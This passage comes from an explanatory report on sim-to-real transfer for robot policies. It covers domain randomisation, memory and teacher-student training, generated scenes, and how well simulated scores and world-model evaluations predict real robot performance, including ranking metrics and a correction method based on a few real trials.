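| All of these | 0 | 0 | 6 |

With only ten trials per policy, the difference between 13 and 8.5 could easily be luck, but the drop to 2 or 0 is too large for that. Leaving out sensor noise mattered more when a camera system tracked the block instead of the more precise markers, cutting the median from 11.5 to 3.5. Removing the added effects did as much damage as removing the variation in physics, so random parameters explain only part of the policy's success. Those effects made the simulator more complete as well as more varied.

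Randomising the simulation made training much slower. The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience, which took 1.5 hours to compute, to learn the task without any randomisation. Reaching the same level with all of the randomisation took about 100 years of experience and 50 hours of computing.

### Widening the ranges automatically

A year later, after modifying the hand and the simulator, OpenAI's researchers ran the same policy on the hand again, and its median fell from 13 to 2. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports this result and describes a method that reduces the need to tune the ranges manually.

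Automatic domain randomisation starts from a single calibrated simulator, with every parameter's range at zero width. From time to time, the program sets one parameter to the edge of its range, draws the others at random from theirs, and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that edge, it compares their average with two thresholds. It moves the edge outwards if the average is above the upper threshold and back in if it is below the lower one, so the task gets harder only as fast as the policy improves.

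The team measured how far the ranges had spread with

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\phi_i^{L}$ and $\phi_i^{H}$ are the lower and upper ends of the range for parameter $i$. Doubling the width of every range raises $\mathcal{H}$ by 0.69. The team tested each of six policies on the block task in 500 simulated trials and ten real ones.

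| Ranges | Spread $\mathcal{H}$ | Median in simulation | Median on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | at most −0.348 | 50 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 50 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 50 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, extra large | 0.305 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, largest | 0.393 | 50 | 42 |

The fairest comparison is between the policy with manually chosen ranges and the one with large automatic ranges, because both trained for the same time with the same settings. Their medians on the hand were 1 and 11.5. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single run, so those with wider ranges had also trained for longer. The two largest policies were also trained with more computing power. The table therefore can't show how much of the rise to 42 came from wider ranges and how much from extra training.

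Randomisation made an even clearer difference to the camera system, which estimated the Rubik's cube's position and orientation. A network trained without randomised images misjudged the orientation by 4° in simulation and by 129° on real images, close to the average error of about 127° from random guessing. The network trained with randomised images was slightly worse in simulation, with an error of 6.5°, but its error on real images was only 7.8°.

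For the Rubik's cube, an ordinary program worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out without dropping the cube. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months. OpenAI reported that the hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and in 20% when it took 26. In most of the team's experiments, the cube had sensors that measured the angles of its faces, because reading them from camera images was harder.

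Other groups adopted the method. According to *DexReMoE* (2025), a later system called DeXtreme used extensive randomisation to transfer a similar skill to a different robot hand with cameras alone. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) applies automatic widening to sensor noise, delays and physical properties in the DeXtreme task, and compares training methods at the same level of randomisation so that none benefits from an easier simulator.

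### Why memory matters

The policy for OpenAI's hand was a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. When Andrychowicz and colleagues removed this memory, the median number of consecutive successful rotations on the real hand fell from 13 to 3.5. They tested the versions at different times, on a robot that often broke and needed repair, so this comparison is less reliable than the one for randomisation. But in a simulator without randomisation, policies with and without memory learned equally well, so memory seems to help specifically when the physics varies.

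The likely reason is that a policy with memory can identify which simulator it is in. After five seconds with a simulated block, the contents of the network's memory correctly predicted in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average, even though the network had not been trained to estimate the block's size.

In the box example, a policy with memory could nudge the box, see how far it slid, and then push fast or carefully. If the nudge lowered the success rate by 3 points on every floor, this policy would succeed 65%, 93% and 95% of the time. Its average of 84% is higher than that of either other policy, and its worst result is only 3 points below the careful policy's. A policy without memory can't do this, because it no longer has the result of the nudge when it pushes the box.

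Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, turned this idea into a theorem. In their model, the program draws one simulator uniformly from a set, and the agent spends an episode of $H$ steps in it without knowing which one it is. They assume that training finds the policy with the best average score, and that this policy can use everything the agent has observed so far. They then compare its real score with that of the best policy for the real environment $M^{*}$:

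$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{M^{*}} - V^{\pi}_{M^{*}}$$

This loss compares two policies in the real environment, unlike the performance gap. With a reward of at most 1 per step, it cannot exceed the episode length $H$. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss grows no faster than $\log^3 H$ if the set of simulators is finite and every two simulators respond clearly differently to at least one action in some state. If some simulators are nearly alike, or if the set is infinite but varies smoothly, the loss grows roughly with $\sqrt{H}$. When an episode grows from 1,000 steps to 100,000, the available reward grows 100 times, while $\sqrt{H}$ grows 10 times and $\log^3 H$ less than 5 times. The agent loses reward mainly while it is learning which environment it is in, and this matters less in a long episode.

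The theorem rests on two strong assumptions. One is that the real environment is exactly one of the simulators in the set, which is never quite true of a robot. The other is that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. Chen and colleagues consider this natural for many robotics tasks, since an arm can always move back to an earlier position. They prove that without it, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$, which makes the guarantee useless. A hand that drops its block can't pick it up again, so it may lose the block while finding out how slippery it is. The theorem therefore doesn't cover OpenAI's hand, even though memory apparently helped it.

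*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) shows that even a short memory can let a linear policy stabilize sets of systems that it otherwise could not. The paper studies linear systems, whose next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control signal. For some sets of these systems, no single linear rule based only on the current state can keep them all stable, but one that also uses a few earlier values can. Without memory, developers would have to shrink the set or use a nonlinear rule, because neither different training ranges nor more training would make a linear rule work for the whole set.

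### Teachers that know the true parameters

Reinforcement learning alone is a slow way for a policy to learn what to remember, because the reward doesn't identify which simulator the policy was in. Rapid motor adaptation, one of the methods in Aljalbout and colleagues' survey, gets this information directly from the simulator. In the first of its two training stages, a teacher policy receives the true friction, mass and other parameters $\xi$. An encoder network $\mu$ compresses them into a short list of numbers, $z = \mu(\xi)$, and reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.

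In the second stage, a student network $f$ learns to estimate $z$ from the last $k$ states and actions, by minimising

$$\left\| f(s_{t-k}, a_{t-k}, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) - z \right\|^2$$

On the real robot, nobody knows $\xi$, so the policy uses the student's estimate. For example, if an arm keeps moving less than the policy commands, the estimate shifts towards the values for weak motors. The policy then commands larger movements, as it learned to do in simulation.

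The student doesn't have to identify every parameter. If a heavy robot with strong motors and a light one with weak motors need the same commands, the encoder can give both the same $z$. This can also help with effects that the simulator lacks. For example, a low battery affects the robot much as weak motors do, so the policy may compensate for it even if the simulator didn't model the battery.

Other methods train the student to copy the teacher's actions instead of estimating $z$. But a teacher that knows the floor's friction never needs to nudge the box first, so a student that only copies it will never learn to nudge and will have to guess how hard to push. The survey describes a humanoid walking policy by Radosavovic and colleagues that combines copying with reinforcement learning to deal with such differences in knowledge. With the extra reward, the student can learn to gather information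 that the teacher already had.

### What tolerance costs

A policy that has to work in many simulators may perform worse in each of them than one trained for that simulator alone. If it can't tell the simulators apart, it has to compromise, for example by gripping every object tightly in case it is slippery. Memory reduces this loss but doesn't remove it, because the policy must still act before it has learned which simulator it is in. Some of the loss may also come from limited training, because the same number of attempts has to cover more conditions.

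The developers also have to choose the ranges. Ranges that are too narrow may not cover the real robot, while ranges that are too wide may include simulators in which nobody could do the task, such as one where the block is too slippery to hold. Some methods in the survey use real recordings to set the ranges. This is close to system identification, but it produces a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. Automatic widening avoids ranges that are too wide because it stops when the policy fails. But it keeps widening a range as long as the policy succeeds, whether or not the real robot differs from the simulator in that respect.

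With both methods, people still choose which effects to vary, and a policy has no particular protection against effects they leave out. OpenAI's hand sometimes got stuck when an edge of the block caught in a screw hole that the simulator left out. The team also tried a ball, and the hand rarely managed more than a few rotations in a row. They suspected that they had not varied the parameters for rolling, or that a rolling object is more sensitive to details such as the screw holes. The small random forces in training were meant to stand in for missing physics, but they are a poor substitute for the effect of an edge catching in a hole.

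Randomisation can also make a policy miss good solutions. The hand had pressure sensors in its fingertips, but the team didn't connect them to the policy, because their readings depended on temperature, air pressure and the shape of the contact, which were hard to simulate. This made transfer easier, but it also kept the policy from ever learning to feel the block slipping. Jakobi's minimal simulations had the same limitation.

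### Generated scenes

OpenAI's robot hand worked in one cage with one kind of object at a time. A robot that tidies kitchens will encounter too many different rooms and objects for people to simulate manually. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI models to build the simulations. A language model turned an instruction such as "put the pen in the pen holder" into a plan of the scene, and another system generated the objects and background in 3D. The language model then rejected physically implausible scenes.

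The policy was a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces arm movements. After it had learned from real demonstrations, the team trained it further by reinforcement learning in up to 100 generated scenes, varying the lighting and the positions of the camera, robot and objects. To measure the effect of scene variety, they trained policies on different numbers of scenes and tested each policy in simulation on its training scenes and on 50 new ones.

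| Training scenes | Success in those scenes | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% |

Training on more scenes made the policies worse in those scenes and much better in new ones. Going from 25 scenes to 50 brought almost no further gain in new scenes. Choi and colleagues point out that all the policies had the same amount of training, so those with more scenes trained less on each one. The benefit might have continued with more computing power.

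The team also ran 240 trials on a real arm, in 12 scenes that included some unfamiliar objects. The original policy succeeded in 21.7% of its trials, and the one trained on 100 generated scenes succeeded in 75%. Most of the improvement came from fewer handling failures, such as missed grasps and dropped objects, which fell from 66.7% of trials to 18.3%. This is good evidence that training in generated scenes helped on a real robot. It doesn't show that variety was the reason, because the real-arm trials didn't include the policies trained on fewer scenes. The tests also covered only tasks that involved picking up one object and placing it on or in another.

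This policy began with real demonstrations, so it doesn't show what simulation can do alone. MolmoB0T, a manipulation policy trained only on simulated data, had a reported success rate of 79.2% on real pick-and-place tasks. That can't be compared directly with the 75% in Choi's trials because the robots, objects and scenes were different.

### Training on real and simulated demonstrations together

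If a team has some real demonstrations, it can also mix them with simulated ones throughout training, which is called co-training. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, gave a robot arm 50 real demonstrations of each of three tasks: placing a block on a coaster, sweeping a cube into a dustpan, and pushing a connector into a socket with about 3 millimetres of clearance. They also made 1,000 simulated demonstrations by taking five real ones, cutting them into segments and adapting these to new object positions. The policy learned to imitate both sets by minimising

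$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$ are its average errors on the two sets. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so each real demonstration counted about 20 times as much as a simulated one. The real set shows the policy what the camera and arm are really like, while the simulated set covers many more starting positions.

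Imitation teaches a policy what success looks like but not how its own attempts fail. The team therefore let the policy practise in 128 copies of a digital twin, a simulation built to match the real set-up. The simulator recorded how far each attempt got before it failed, so that training could reinforce a good grasp even if the robot later dropped the block. The policy also continued to train on the real demonstrations, which kept it from learning behaviour that worked only in the simulator.

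The best version succeeded in 84.4% of 90 real trials under familiar conditions and in 72.2% with a different tablecloth, background and lighting. A policy trained with a standard reinforcement learning method scored 3.3 points lower under familiar conditions and 4.4 points lower under the changed ones. These differences amount to three and four successes in 90 trials, which is too few to show that the new training signal beats the standard one.

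### Learning after deployment

All of these methods finish training before the robot starts work. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and argue against it. They write that no training period can cover everything an agent will meet, and that the world keeps changing after deployment as parts wear out, people change their habits and owners want new things. In their view, an agent that still receives a score for its actions after deployment should keep learning from it. The simulation gap is one of their main examples, because domain randomisation and system identification both assume that a team can deal with the gap before deployment.

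The history of OpenAI's hand supports part of this argument. Its policy had memory and had trained across wide ranges of friction and mass, but its median still fell from 13 to 2 after a year of changes to the equipment. Memory lets a policy adjust within the range of situations it has practised, without changing its network. Further training changes the network, so the policy can in principle handle conditions that the simulator didn't include.

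The two commercial successes that Behdin and colleagues describe are software services. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and retrains on the programmers' responses every 1.5 to 2 hours. The retraining cut the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the share that programmers accepted by 28%. At Lyft, a ride-hailing company, the algorithm that matches drivers to passengers learns from each match, which added more than $30 million a year in revenue. Both systems get a lot of feedback, and one bad suggestion or match does little harm.

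Robots usually have neither advantage. In simulation, the reward often depends on information that a real robot can't measure, such as which surfaces are touching, so a deployed robot may not get a usable score. Learning also requires the agent to try actions whose results it doesn't know. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and experiments with 1% of them takes 360 experimental actions an hour. For a humanoid lifting a patient, just one of those could cause an injury. Developers can restrict the experiments to actions they believe are safe, but they need a model of the robot to identify them, and that model has a simulation gap too.

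Continued learning also makes safety tests go out of date. A team can test a fixed policy for months before installing it on every robot, but if the policy keeps learning after that, the results may no longer apply. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive trials before they introduced theirs worldwide. A robotics team could collect data from working robots, retrain the policy elsewhere, and test each new version before installing it. The robots would then adapt more slowly, and they would still run a fixed policy between updates.

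## Does a simulated score predict a real one? Matched robot trials

Testing every new version of a policy before installing it takes many trials, and on a real robot somebody has to reset the scene after each one. Teams would therefore like to run most of the tests in simulation. Simulated scores can be useful even if the success rates are wrong, as long as they rank the policies in the right order. Researchers call this ranking agreement. A simulator that adds 20 points to every policy's success rate has a performance gap of 20 points and perfect ranking agreement. Researchers measure both by running the same policies on matching tasks in simulation and on a robot.

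### Measures of agreement

Suppose a team tests four policies both ways and gets these success rates:

| Policy | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 30% |
| D | 50% | 20% |

The simulator overestimates success by 25 points on average. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how close the pairs of scores come to lying on a rising straight line:

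$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the simulated and real scores of policy $i$, and the bars denote averages. For the four policies, $r = 1200/\sqrt{1000 \times 1700} = 0.92$, where 1 would mean a perfect line and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Adding 20 points to every simulated score would raise each $x_i$ and $\bar{x}$ equally and leave $r$ unchanged, so a high correlation does not show that the performance gap is small.

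Spearman's coefficient uses only the policies' ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s rank in simulation and its rank in reality, and there are $n$ policies without ties, then

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A and B have swapped places, which gives $r_s = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also takes into account how much a ranking mistake matters. For each policy, it finds all the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest difference in real success among them, and then averages these over the policies:

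$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\; |y_i-y_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\text{simulation and reality order } i \text{ and } j \text{ differently}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A and B each contribute 10 points, and C and D contribute nothing, so the MMRV is 5 points, or 0.05. If B's real success rate were 61% instead of 70%, Spearman's coefficient would still be 0.8 but the MMRV would fall to 0.005. Despite the correlation of 0.92, a team that installed the policy with the best simulated score would choose A, whose real success rate is 10 points lower than B's.

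Correlations also depend on which policies the team compares. Suppose the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points across policies and are unrelated to how good a policy is. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation will be about $20/\sqrt{20^2+5^2} = 0.97$. If they have a standard deviation of only 3 points, it will be about 0.51. A simulator that separates good policies from bad ones well can therefore still be a poor guide to whether this month's version is better than last month's.

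### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of this kind in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, using robots that drive to a given point indoors. They scanned their laboratory in 3D, built a copy of it in the Habitat simulator, and ran nine policies in both. With the settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18.

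The main cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, and the policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding through places where a real robot would get stuck. After the team turned sliding off and tuned other settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. That figure is probably a little high, because the team had looked for settings that raised it.

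The Khepera controllers that circled a noise-free arena exploited their simulator's errors. The navigation trials show that such exploits can also distort comparisons between policies. If every policy had gained equally from sliding, the simulated scores would all have been too high but would still have correlated with the real ones.

### SIMPLER and a later re-test

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests meant to fairly score robot-arm policies trained on real recordings. They traced disagreements between simulated and real scores to differences in how the images look and how the arm responds to the same command. To reduce these differences, they placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and used system identification to match the arm's movements. They introduced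 a metric called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) and reported a strong correlation between simulated and real performance for the policies and tasks they studied.

A later study, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), found much weaker agreement. It compared three simulators, including SIMPLER, with the same 1,115 real trials, which covered five vision-language-action policies and nine tabletop tasks. The researchers varied the lighting and image quality, object layout, instruction wording, and the objects themselves, and computed the ranking separately for each kind of change.

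| Simulator | Average Spearman | Average Pearson | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER's average covers only three of the four kinds of change because it had no test with unfamiliar objects. Its Spearman coefficient was 0.7 for changes in appearance, 0.3 for layout and 0.2 for wording. These coefficients are very rough because they are based on only five policies. Ranking five policies at random would give a coefficient of 0.4 or higher about a quarter of the time. The real ranking is uncertain too. Under each kind of change, each policy had five real trials per task, or 45 over the nine tasks, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.

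The re-test used a different robot and different tasks, so it doesn't refute the original result. It tested whether SIMPLER's approach still works when other people apply it to a new set-up, and the comparison suggests that it doesn't automatically carry over. *SO-101 Bench* concludes from the same study that a simulator is validated only for the policies and equipment in the trials.

The simulators that ranked policies more accurately also tended to match the real robot in which changes caused the most failures. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced success most, followed by changes of layout. REALM reproduced this order, while in VLA-Arena changes of layout did the most harm. Three simulators are too few to establish a general rule, but the link is plausible, because a simulator that exaggerates one difficulty will rank policies that cope with it too high.

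Giving each policy a little extra training on simulated demonstrations before testing it in simulation improved REALM's ranking without any change to the simulator. The average Spearman coefficient rose from 0.700 to 0.875. A policy that has only been trained on real images may do badly in simulation because simulated images look different, which has no bearing on how well it works in reality. Brief training removes that handicap. REALM warns against too much of it, because a policy can start to reproduce fixed movements, and its score then no longer reflects how well it copes with change.

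### Five policies on a cheap arm

*SO-101 Bench* takes policies trained on simulated demonstrations and runs them on a real arm, whereas SIMPLER put policies trained on real data into a simulator. The arm, an SO-101, is 3D-printed, and its parts cost about $120 to $150. The benchmark's digital twin has 138 household objects and four kinds of task: putting objects in a bin, placing one next to another, placing one between two others, and moving one in a given direction until it reaches the next object.

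For the matched trials, the experimenter chose 45 layouts with 40 objects he still owned. He overlaid the simulated objects' outlines on the real overhead camera's view and placed the real objects to match. Four of the five entries were vision-language-action models. The fifth was an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote code to move the arm and used one of the other four, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping. Each entry ran once per layout in simulation and once on the real arm.

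| Policy | Simulation | Real arm | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 points |

The policies rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The Pearson correlation is 0.90. But simulation overestimated every policy's success. Of the 225 pairs of trials, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real arm. Much of the overestimate came from the simulated bin, which was too heavy. The simulator also shrank many larger objects to 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size, which probably made them easier to grasp.

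No single correction would fix the scores for every model. The simulation overestimated Galaxea's success rate by 13 points. Subtracting the same 13 points from GR00T's simulated score would give an expected success rate of 42% on the real arm, almost twice the actual rate.

The perfect ranking is also uncertain. On the real arm, GR00T succeeded 11 times, π0.5 eight times and MolmoAct2 seven times, so another 45 trials could easily change the order. The 95% confidence interval for the MMRV runs from 0 to 0.169, so the trials can't rule out typical ranking errors of up to 17 points. When the benchmark's author gave partial credit for binning some of four objects, the Spearman coefficient fell from 1.00 to 0.90. The agent's lead over Galaxea, 29 successes to 24, could also be luck, since the agent solved ten layouts that Galaxea failed but failed five that Galaxea solved.

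Two features of the experiment made agreement between simulated and real scores more likely. The operator scored the real trials himself, although he followed written rules. The four learned policies were trained to imitate demonstrations, so they had little chance to exploit errors in the simulator's scoring. Reinforcement learning in the same twin would introduce the optimisation bias described earlier, and the ranking might then not hold, as the sliding robots showed.

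### Scenes built from photographs

A camera on a robot's wrist captures much of the room as the arm moves, so simulating a policy that uses one requires a realistic background. In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) filmed three robot workspaces and converted the videos into 3D scenes made of small coloured blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. They compared two policies on each of three tasks in each scene, with 20 real and 80 simulated trials per policy.

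In eight of the nine comparisons, the policy that did better in simulation also did better in real trials, although the simulated success rates were off by an average of 31.4 points. In the ninth, the two policies succeeded in 40% and 35% of real trials, a difference of one success in 20, but in 37.5% and 73.75% of simulated trials. Either ranking could be wrong. Guessing would get eight or more right only 2% of the time if the nine results were independent, but each task used the same two policies in all three scenes, so the study compared only three pairs of policies.

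Nishizawa and colleagues also deliberately damaged the scenes to see when the ranking would become wrong. Holes in the ceiling or blobs floating above the table reduced the agreement to seven out of nine. Rebuilding the scenes from a narrower camera view, with 30% of the frames removed at random, reduced it to six. Most of these changes came from one comparison between policies that had performed almost equally well in the undamaged scene, with 15 and 14 successes in 80. The team then tried to use standard measures of image quality to predict which scenes would give a wrong ranking. The best measure was right in 32 of 45 cases, fewer than the 35 they would have got right by calling every scene reliable.

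The objects in the scene may need as much care as the background. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026) built two simulations of a two-armed robot station from the same photographs and video. For the default version, they followed a published recipe, guessed the objects' sizes by eye and left friction at the simulator's standard value. For the other, they used their own company's software, measured the objects against a printed board of known size, and estimated each object's mass and friction. They tested two policies on five tasks, with 20 trials of each policy on each task in each simulation and on the real robot.

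The more careful version had an average error of 7.0 points, compared with 17.5 for the default. The 95% interval for the difference is 5 to 17 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The careful version's scores also had a higher correlation with the real scores, 0.90 compared with 0.51, but the interval for that difference includes zero. The default's errors probably arose partly because it built hollow objects out of solid convex blocks, which filled in the bowls and the mug.

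The company, Kaedim, had a commercial interest in the result and paid for the real trials. To reduce the risk of bias, it had an outside firm, Robocurve, run the trials and control the scoring. But Kaedim controlled the entire simulated comparison, and the team acknowledges that some of its choices may have favoured its own product. For example, it gave the default recipe one photograph per object, while the published version uses several.

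A correlation of 0.90 here also means something different from the 0.90 in *SO-101 Bench*, because Verma and colleagues computed it across ten combinations of task and policy, and most of the variation is between tasks. Both policies did badly at stacking blocks and well at clearing the table, and a simulator can reproduce that pattern without ranking the policies correctly. The real trials showed with confidence which policy was better on only two of the five tasks, and each simulation ranked the policies correctly on one of those and incorrectly on the other. Verma and colleagues therefore chose not to report an MMRV.

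### World models as evaluators

Building a simulated scene takes work even with good software. A world model avoids most of that work. It is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The policy uses the predicted image to choose its next action, and the model then predicts the next image. The test is closed-loop because the policy's actions change what it observes next.

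*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest Pearson correlation of any study described here. The researchers took the opening images from real tests on RoboArena, a public leaderboard for robot policies, and let eight of its policies act inside a world model for 30 seconds at a time. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, graded each of the 4,186 generated videos from 0 to 5. The average grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard. The evaluation took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

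Such a high correlation doesn't require the individual videos to be right. Consider a judge that misreads 23% of successes as failures and 23% of failures as successes. A policy with a true success rate $p$ would get an expected score of

$$0.77\,p + 0.23\,(1-p) = 0.23 + 0.54\,p$$

Suppose a judge mislabels almost a quarter of successes and the same share of failures. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time would score about 34%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time about 66%. The scores rise in a straight line with the true success rates, so with enough trials the correlation approaches 1 despite the wrong verdicts. Real judges are about this accurate. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of thirteen vision-language models as judges of robot videos. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its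 accuracy on failures. Jeon and colleagues used graded scores instead of pass or fail, partly so that a policy would keep credit for its progress if the generated video later went wrong.

Errors cancel in this way only if they affect all the policies alike. According to *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), world models are biased towards success because most of their training recordings show successful demonstrations. If the gripper misses an object, the model may still show the object rising with it. A policy that often misses benefits more from this than one that rarely does, so the difference between their simulated scores shrinks.

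*DreamTrue* altered recorded arm movements so that some would probably fail, and had three people check the model's predicted videos of them. They found implausible interactions in 48% of the initial model's videos, and in 6% after further training that rewarded videos free of visible defects. Nobody had carried out the altered movements on a robot, so the checkers could judge only whether a video looked plausible. A model could pass this test by showing a convincing failure where the real robot would have succeeded.

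*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test because it compares world models with known outcomes. The team ran five policies in seven world models and in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator that served as the reference. RoboTwin isn't reality, but the team could repeat its scenes exactly. The best world model's success rates had an average correlation of 0.597 with RoboTwin's. For the stage at which policies failed, its correlation was 0.052, or practically none. When the team ran the policies in RoboTwin a second time, the correlations between the two runs were 0.942 and 0.903, so randomness explains little of the disagreement.

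In one task, a policy called FastWAM had to arrange blocks by size. It failed to grasp the small block in 66% of the reference trials and failed while placing a block in 16%. When a world model called DreamDojo simulated the task, those rates were 6% and 46%. Engineers who relied on the simulation would try to improve how the policy places blocks, although its main weakness was grasping them.

The world models also missed sudden drops in reliability. In one test, a policy picked up a bottle in every reference trial at one angle, and in none when the team turned the bottle 20 degrees further. Four of the seven world models predicted that the turn would raise the success rate, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 points. Over 60 such pairs of scenes, 95% of the predictions understated the change. Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs for their steep changes, which any model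 that missed the cause would tend to understate, so the 95% isn't a general error rate. The results do show that these models are unreliable at finding the conditions in which a policy stops working, which is a major purpose of safety testing.

*RoboWorld*'s result is compatible with these failures. *RoboWorld* uses a world model that wasn't one of the seven, and it averages each policy's grades over hundreds of varied scenes, while *WorldFailBench* computes correlations within single tasks. Its policies may also have differed more in ability than those in *WorldFailBench*. Averaging removes much of the error from a ranking but can't restore the details of how a policy fails.

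### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A team that needs the real success rate can combine many simulated trials with a few real ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 2,000 simulated layouts. The team picks 50 of those layouts at random and repeats them on the robot, where the policy succeeds in 54%. In simulation, it had succeeded in 72% of the same 50. These layouts were therefore slightly easier than average, by 2 points, and the team can lower its real estimate from 54% to 52%. In general, the estimate is

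$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y}_n + \lambda\left(\bar{x}_N - \bar{x}_n\right)$$

where $\bar{y}_n$ is the real success rate on the $n$ paired layouts, $\bar{x}_n$ is the simulated rate on the same layouts, and $\bar{x}_N$ is the simulated rate on all $N$. The weight $\lambda$, which was 1 in the example, sets how much the team relies on the simulator. The simulator's overall optimism doesn't matter, because it raises $\bar{x}_N$ and $\bar{x}_n$ equally and cancels out.

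The benefit depends on how well simulation predicts individual trials. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a policy's simulated and real outcomes on the same layout, and let $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ be the standard deviations of those outcomes. If simulated trials are so cheap that $N$ is practically unlimited, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y + \lambda^2\sigma_x^2}{n}$$

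It is smallest when $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_y/\sigma_x$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\right)$$

Real trials alone would give a variance of $\sigma_y^2/n$, so using the simulator multiplies the number of real trials needed by $1-\rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.9$ this factor is 0.19, so 19 paired trials are as informative as 100 real trials without a simulator. With $\rho = 0.5$ the team still needs 75 paired trials. If $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are equal and the team keeps $\lambda$ at 1, a correlation of 0.5 saves no real trials, and a lower one makes the estimate worse than one from the real trials alone.

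In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) developed SureSim, a method of this kind that adds confidence intervals that remain valid with few trials. In their tests on robot-arm policies, it reduced the number of real trials needed by roughly 20 to 25%. By the formula above, that reduction corresponds to a correlation of 0.45 to 0.5.

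The high correlations reported earlier in this section can't be used for $\rho$ because they compare averages across policies or tasks, and the correlation between single trials is usually much lower. The counts in *SO-101 Bench* imply values of 0.20 for GR00T, 0.28 for Galaxea, 0.36 for π0.5, 0.45 for the agent and 0.75 for MolmoAct2. For the first four, even the best choice of $\lambda$ would reduce the number of real trials needed by only 4% to 20%. For MolmoAct2 the reduction would be 57%, mainly because it failed both in simulation and on the real robot on 34 of the 45 layouts. These estimates are rough. A team could probably raise the correlations by averaging several simulated trials of each layout, since some of the mismatch comes from chance in a single simulated trial.

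The correction is only valid if the team picks the paired layouts at random from the conditions it cares about, so fifty trials in a tidy laboratory can't correct a simulator for cluttered kitchens. The team also has to choose $\lambda$ and run the paired trials again for each new policy, because the simulator's overestimate and the correlation between trials differed so much among the five policies on the SO-101.

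## Software agents trained with simulated users and tools

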